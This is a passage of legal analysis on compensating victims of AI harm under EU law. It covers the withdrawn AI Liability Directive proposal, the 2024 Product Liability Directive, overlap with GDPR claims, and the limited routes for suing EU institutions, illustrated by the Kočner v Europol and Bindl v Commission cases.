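Hacker proposed strict liability, with a cap on compensation, for high-risk systems that should not harm anyone when they work properly, such as medical AI. Credit scoring and recruitment systems would face only rebuttable presumptions, because they are meant to turn some people down. The triage system is hard to place in either group because it is medical AI but also decides who waits, and in an overcrowded emergency department even a perfect ranking could leave someone worse off.

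Two studies for the Parliament considered strict liability. Hacker (2024) criticised the Commission's cost-benefit analysis of strict liability as abridged and discussed a mixed system of fault-based and strict liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, the study's options included caps on compensation and broader presumptions of negligence. Hacker had already argued for strict liability in an earlier paper, so the study is not independent support for that paper. A 2025 study went further, recommending strict liability without monetary limits for high-risk systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. Its proposal also dropped the development-risk defence, which protects manufacturers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

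Under strict liability, the patient would have to show only that the system's ranking caused her injury, without investigating the training data. Her claim would be much easier to prove than that of the nurse's patient, so strict liability needs a justification other than equal protection. Hacker's justification was that those who profit from a risky technology should bear its full costs, which would also discourage companies from using it where the harm outweighs the benefit.

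### Article 10 of the 2024 Directive

Article 10 of the 2024 Directive, which is now in force, keeps the burden of proof on the claimant but provides several rebuttable presumptions that can help the claimant meet it.

A court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must presume that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect. Where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link, or both are likely.

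If the developer puts the triage system on the market in 2027, the patient could argue that ranking a heart attack as low priority is an obvious malfunction, like the exploding glass bottle in the Directive's preamble. Hacker thought such arguments would work better for systems that sort into categories than for those that produce scores, because anyone can see that a category is wrong. A later diagnosis can show that a triage ranking was wrong, but the developer could reply that even a safe system sometimes misses an unusual case.

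Her better route is probably the rule for excessively difficult cases. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it. Unlike Article 4 of the AILD proposal, this rule also makes it easier to prove the defect, the counterpart of fault in a negligence claim. It applies to all products, whether or not they are high-risk. In these respects, the Directive helps her more than the EDPS's specific recommendations would have.

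However, Recital 48 expressly rejects reversing the burden of proof, and the patient must still show that a defect is likely. The Directive does not define "likely". If it means "more likely than not", the rule adds little in a country such as Ireland, where that is already the usual standard in civil cases. Hacker also argued that a claim over a product's design is closer to a fault claim than it seems, because the claimant must show that the manufacturer should have designed the product differently.

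The clinician's signature matters much less here because, under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the defect also caused the damage. The developer could still argue that the clinician's decision was the only cause, but it could not argue that it should pay less because the clinician was also careless.

The Directive does not help the patient sue the hospital unless the hospital built the system or substantially modified it. A claim over the hospital's failure to train its staff still falls under national fault law, without the presumption that the AILD proposal would have provided.

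### When the rules come up for review

The Commission had planned to leave no-fault liability for operators such as the hospital to a later review, because in 2022 the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely available. Article 5 of the AILD proposal set this review for five years after the deadline for national legislation, which was two years after the directive's entry into force. The EDPS asked for a shorter period but did not suggest one, and the 2024 text kept the five years.

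A very early review would have had few judgments to examine, since the rules applied only to damage after the national deadline. But the proposal required member states to send the Commission annual data, so an interim report after two or three years would have been practical. It could have shown whether victims were giving up before reaching court, which judgments alone cannot show.

The 2024 Directive requires an evaluation by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that. The first report must cover costs and benefits, a comparison with other developed countries, and the availability of product liability insurance. The Directive does not require the Commission to consider no-fault liability for those who use AI systems, so there is no longer a set date for answering that question, which the AILD review was meant to address.

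## Data protection claims and harm caused by EU institutions

An AI system that injures someone or treats them unfairly has often processed their personal data, so the victim may have a claim under data protection law as well as liability law. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for material and non-material damage from the "controller", who decides why and how to process the data, or the "processor", who handles the data on the controller's behalf. The claimant must prove an infringement, damage and a link between them. The controller or processor then escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The GDPR is more favourable to victims on this point than the AILD proposal was, so they had good reason to want the new rules to leave GDPR claims unchanged.

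### The clause missing from the AILD proposal

Article 2(3)(a) of the European Commission's PLD proposal stated that the directive would not affect EU data protection law. Article 1(3) of the AILD proposal also listed rules that the directive would not affect, but it did not include the GDPR. It listed EU rules on transport liability, rights under the product liability rules, parts of the Digital Services Act, and national rules on fault and proof.

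The EDPS thought the omission could create legal uncertainty and asked for the same clause in both texts. It read the PLD clause as letting victims base a claim on product liability rules, data protection law or both, and it wanted them to have the same choice under the AILD proposal.

A court would probably not have concluded from the omission that the AILD replaced the GDPR in AI cases. The Commission's explanatory memorandum lists the GDPR among the laws on which a claim could rest, and describes the proposal as only making such claims easier to prove. However, according to the memorandum, the directive did not affect "Union or national rules" on who bears the burden of proof, while Article 1(3)(d) protected only national rules. Because the GDPR's rule is a Union rule, a company could have argued that the newer, AI-specific provisions replaced it. One line in Article 1(3) preserving the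 GDPR's rule would have ruled out that argument.

The clause would have needed careful drafting. The memorandum implies that someone suing under the GDPR could also have used the AILD's evidence rules. If the clause had stated only that the directive "shall not affect" data protection law, a defendant might have argued that GDPR claims fell outside the directive. The EDPS wanted victims to keep every means of redress, but it did not address whether they could use the tools of one law in a claim under the other.

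The updated text that the Commission sent to national delegations in the Council of the EU in July 2024 did not add the clause. Its only change to Article 1(3) was to insert the final number of the Digital Services Act.

The EDPS also cautioned that roles under AI law and data protection law do not match. A company that develops an AI system and sells it to a bank is the "provider". If it never handles the bank's customer data, it is neither controller nor processor. If it runs the system for the bank on its own servers, it is probably a processor, and if it uses the customers' data to improve its own product, it is probably a controller for that purpose. A victim who identifies the right defendant under one law could therefore sue the wrong one under the other. The EDPS asked legislators to give this "special consideration" but did not include it in its seven recommendations. Perhaps there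 was little to recommend, since the AI Act assigns duties based on who makes or operates a system and the GDPR based on who controls the data.

### What counts as damage under the 2024 Directive

The European Union's 2024 Directive keeps the data protection clause, now in Article 2(4)(a). How much the clause matters depends on how often the same event gives rise to both kinds of claim. In 2023 the EDPS expected few such cases, because the PLD proposal covered only material losses. The final text is different in several ways:

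| Type of harm | 2022 PLD proposal | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Covered | Covered |
| Damage to property | Covered, unless the property is only for professional use | Covered, with the same exception |
| Damage to data | Loss or corruption, unless the data are only for professional use | Destruction or corruption, unless the data have any professional use |
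| Non-material loss, such as pain and suffering | Left to national law | Covered if it results from the harm above and national law compensates it |
| Privacy infringement, discrimination or pure economic loss | Not listed as damage | Does not trigger liability by itself |

The rule on non-material loss makes overlap with the GDPR more likely, since a victim may now be able to claim under either law for distress that follows an injury or the destruction of data. The rule on data makes overlap less likely. If a defective update ruins a laptop that a freelance photographer also uses for family pictures, the laptop is covered because its use is only partly professional, but a folder that mixes client work with family pictures may not be. Legislators excluded such data to avoid "litigation in an excessive number of cases".

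The change from "loss" to "destruction" also removed an ambiguity. Under the 2022 wording, a person whose files leaked had at least a weak argument that losing control of their data was a "loss" of data. Recital 20 of the final text distinguishes destruction and corruption from data leaks and breaches of data protection rules, and leaves compensation for those breaches to other laws.

The exclusion in the last row comes from recital 24 and had no counterpart in the proposal. It probably changed little, because the proposal's list of damage was already closed. The words "by themselves" limit the exclusion, so if a defective product exposes someone's secrets and the exposure causes medically certified depression, the depression could count as personal injury. Under recital 21, the condition must affect the person's general state of health and be one that could require therapy or treatment,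 so ordinary embarrassment would not be enough.

### A health app that harms two users

Suppose a health app uses an AI component from another company to organise medical records. After a faulty update, the component overwrites a diabetic woman's insulin history with wrong figures and sends a man's HIV test result to a stranger.

The woman can sue the app's manufacturer under the 2024 Directive for the corruption of her data. She can also sue the component's manufacturer if the component was defective and made the app defective. Her claim covers material losses, such as the cost of reconstructing the history. If the app restores the records free of charge from a backup, she may have no material loss. But if she relies on the wrong figures, injects too much insulin and ends up in hospital, she can claim for personal injury, including lost income and, where national law allows it, pain and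 suffering.

She may also have a GDPR claim against the app company, if it is the controller, because the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and protect it against accidental damage. That claim could cover her worry about the corrupted records even if she never injected the wrong dose. She could rely on both laws, but presumably could not recover the same loss twice.

The man has no claim under the Directive for the leak alone. His most obvious option is to claim compensation from the app company under the GDPR, which covers distress as well as financial loss. He must show actual damage, but he does not need a medical diagnosis. If the component's developer only supplied the software and never handled users' data, he cannot sue it under the GDPR, even if its bad code caused the leak. The woman can sue that developer as a manufacturer. The EDPS was worried about this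 mismatch of roles, which leaves the man dependent on the app company's solvency unless national fault law gives him a claim against the developer.

### How EU institutions are liable

The EDPS's first recommendation concerned people harmed by EU institutions' own AI systems. A directive binds member states but does not bind the Commission or Europol in the same way. Both proposals addressed their rules on disclosure and presumptions to national courts, but claims for damage caused by EU institutions go to the EU courts under Article 340(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).

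The EU courts apply three conditions, which *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) sets out:

1. The institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule intended to confer rights on individuals.
2. The claimant suffered damage.
3. The breach caused the damage.

The claimant normally has to prove all three. Whether a breach is "sufficiently serious" depends largely on how much discretion the institution had. If the rule left the institution little or no choice, breaking it may be enough. If the institution had to weigh competing interests, the claimant must show that it clearly and gravely exceeded the limits of its discretion. An institution that chooses an AI system for a complicated task could often argue that it had such discretion.

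The same conditions make data protection claims against EU institutions harder. The institutions fall under Regulation 2018/1725 instead of the GDPR. Like the GDPR, the regulation gives people a right to compensation, but subject to the conditions in the Treaties. If an EU agency leaks someone's medical file, that person has to prove that the breach was serious, which they would not have to do if a company had leaked it. The opinion does not mention this difference, which the EDPS could have used to support its recommendation.

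### How wide is the gap?

The EDPS wrote that neither proposal would appear to apply to damage from AI systems "produced and/or used" by EU institutions. This is too broad. If an EU agency buys the robot mower and it runs over a visitor's foot, the visitor can sue the manufacturer in a national court under the 2024 Directive, just as the neighbour could, because the manufacturer's liability does not depend on who was using the mower. Under the AILD proposal, someone harmed by an AI system that an institution had bought could likewise have sued the system's private developer for fault.

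But many of the AI systems that EU institutions use sort information about people and rarely cause physical harm. Suppose an agency's system wrongly flags a researcher's grant application as fraudulent, and she loses the grant and perhaps her reputation. Neither loss triggers liability under the 2024 Directive. If the agency was careless in using the system, her only claim against it is under Article 340(2). If a private foundation had made the same mistake with a high-risk system, the AILD proposal would have given her a right to evidence and possibly a presumption of causation.

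The gap is widest for systems that institutions build themselves. The 2024 Directive treats someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, but it applies only to products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity. An internal fraud detector would probably fall outside it, and national courts could not hear the claim against the EU anyway. Similarly, if an institution buys a system and substantially modifies it, the original manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. The victim is then left with a claim against the institution.

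The EDPS also wanted victims of EU institutions to have the same protection as victims of national authorities. The existing rules are closer here, because a state's liability for breaching EU law depends on conditions similar to those for an EU institution's liability. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) reports two judgments of 8 September 2026 about wrong decisions by national courts. A Romanian farmer could not rely on rules for measuring agricultural land, because those rules protect the EU's finances and do not confer rights on individuals. Former employees of a Portuguese airline could rely on rules about business transfers, which protect workers, although the national court still had to decide whether the breach was serious enough. The same distinction would apply to people suing over AI, since a ban on discrimination clearly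 confers rights on individuals but a duty to register a system in a public database might not.

Even so, people harmed by a national authority may also have an easier claim under national law. The AILD proposal might have helped them too, since the Commission accepted in its memorandum that it could apply to state liability. In that case, it would have put people harmed by EU institutions at a new disadvantage.

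The EU courts could reduce the disadvantage without new legislation. They can require an institution to produce documents, although they do not automatically presume against an institution that refuses. Article 340(2) also requires them to follow "the general principles common to the laws of the Member States". Once all 27 countries have written the 2024 Directive's presumptions into their law, a claimant could argue that easing proof in complex technical cases has become such a principle. This argument is untested, and it is weakened because the presumptions apply only to defective products.

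### What claimants have won

Two recent cases show how people fare against EU institutions over personal data. Neither involved an AI system.

In *Kočner v Europol* (C-755/21 P), the claimant was the Slovak businessman Marian Kočner. During the investigation into the 2018 murder of the journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová, the Slovak authorities asked Europol to extract data from two phones that allegedly belonged to Kočner. Europol returned the data on a hard disk. In May 2019 the Slovak press published material from the phones, including transcripts of intimate conversations between Kočner and his girlfriend. Kočner claimed €100,000 from Europol for the publication and for a report that linked his name to "mafia lists".

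The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed the claim in September 2021. Agence Europe's *EU General Court rejects Marian Kočner's appeal against Europol* notes that the court applied the usual conditions, all of which must be met. The court held that Kočner had not proved that Europol's conduct caused the damage, or that Europol had drawn up the lists. He could not easily have shown whether the conversations had leaked from Europol or from the Slovak authorities.

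On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice partly reversed that judgment. It sat as a Grand Chamber, according to *Court of Justice Establishes Joint and Several Liability* (Riehle, 2024). The press release on the ruling, *Data processing* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024), states that Europol and the member state are jointly and severally liable for unlawful data processing during their cooperation. The victim can claim the full amount from either and need not prove which of them was responsible. Europol and the member state can settle the question of responsibility afterwards, before Europol's Management Board. The Court awarded Kočner €2,000, or 2% of what he had asked for.

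This eases the burden of proof when several organisations handled a system and only they know who made the mistake, a problem AI victims often face. But it rests on special EU rules about Europol, so it does not automatically extend to other institutions. Courthouse News reports that a claimant known as BW complained, among other things, that Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, had passed Serbian prosecutors a link to messages tied to him. The General Court found no sufficiently serious breach. Shared responsibility arises only in narrow circumstances, for instance if Europol itself processes data unlawfully, and it does not make the agencies answerable for national investigations.

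In *Bindl v Commission* (T-354/22), Thomas Bindl, who lives in Germany, had used the "Sign in with Facebook" link on a Commission login page to register for an event in March 2022. The link sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. At that time the Commission had not recognised American data protection as adequate, and it had no other safeguard in place for the transfer. On 8 January 2025 the General Court found a sufficiently serious breach and awarded him the €400 he had claimed, because the transfer had left him uncertain about what would happen to his data. According to Goodwin Procter's *EU Court Orders Damages for the Unlawful Transfer of Personal Data*, no EU court had previously compensated non-material damage from a breach of the rules on international transfers.

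Bindl lost his other claims. The court rejected his complaint about transfers through Amazon's network, partly because one connection had gone to a server in Munich and he had caused another to go to the United States. It also refused him €800 for the Commission's handling of his request for information. He appealed on 18 March 2025 (C-211/25 P) and is still seeking the €800 (*Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). He argues that having to sue for damages afterwards does not effectively protect his right to information. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit against European Commission for alleged personal data transfers to third countries* lists the case as under appeal.

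*Bindl* shows that the threshold for a serious breach is not always high. The law set clear conditions for the transfer, and the Commission had met none of them. A claimant who suspects that an institution's AI system is biased would have much more to prove, and awards of €400 and €2,000 would not pay for the experts needed to prove it.

### Has anything closed the gap?

The 2024 Directive has not closed this gap, because it is addressed to member states, and the Commission's 2024 text of the AILD proposal was still written for national courts. No separate measure appears to give victims of EU institutions' AI equivalent help proving their claims. The withdrawal of the AILD proposal made them and victims of private companies more equal, but only because victims of private companies lost the help it would have given them. The EDPS did not propose a particular legal instrument. A regulation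 would be the obvious choice, since it can bind EU institutions directly. *Kočner* shows that EU legislation can make a claim against an agency easier to prove.

The AI Act covers EU institutions that develop or use AI, and it makes the EDPS their supervisor, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. The EDPS can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches. It cannot award compensation, and the fines go to the EU budget, which funds most of the institutions. Its investigations could still help the researcher who lost her grant, because a finding that the agency had broken the AI Act would give her evidence she could hardly have gathered herself. She would still have to persuade the General Court that the breach was sufficiently serious and had caused her to lose the grant.
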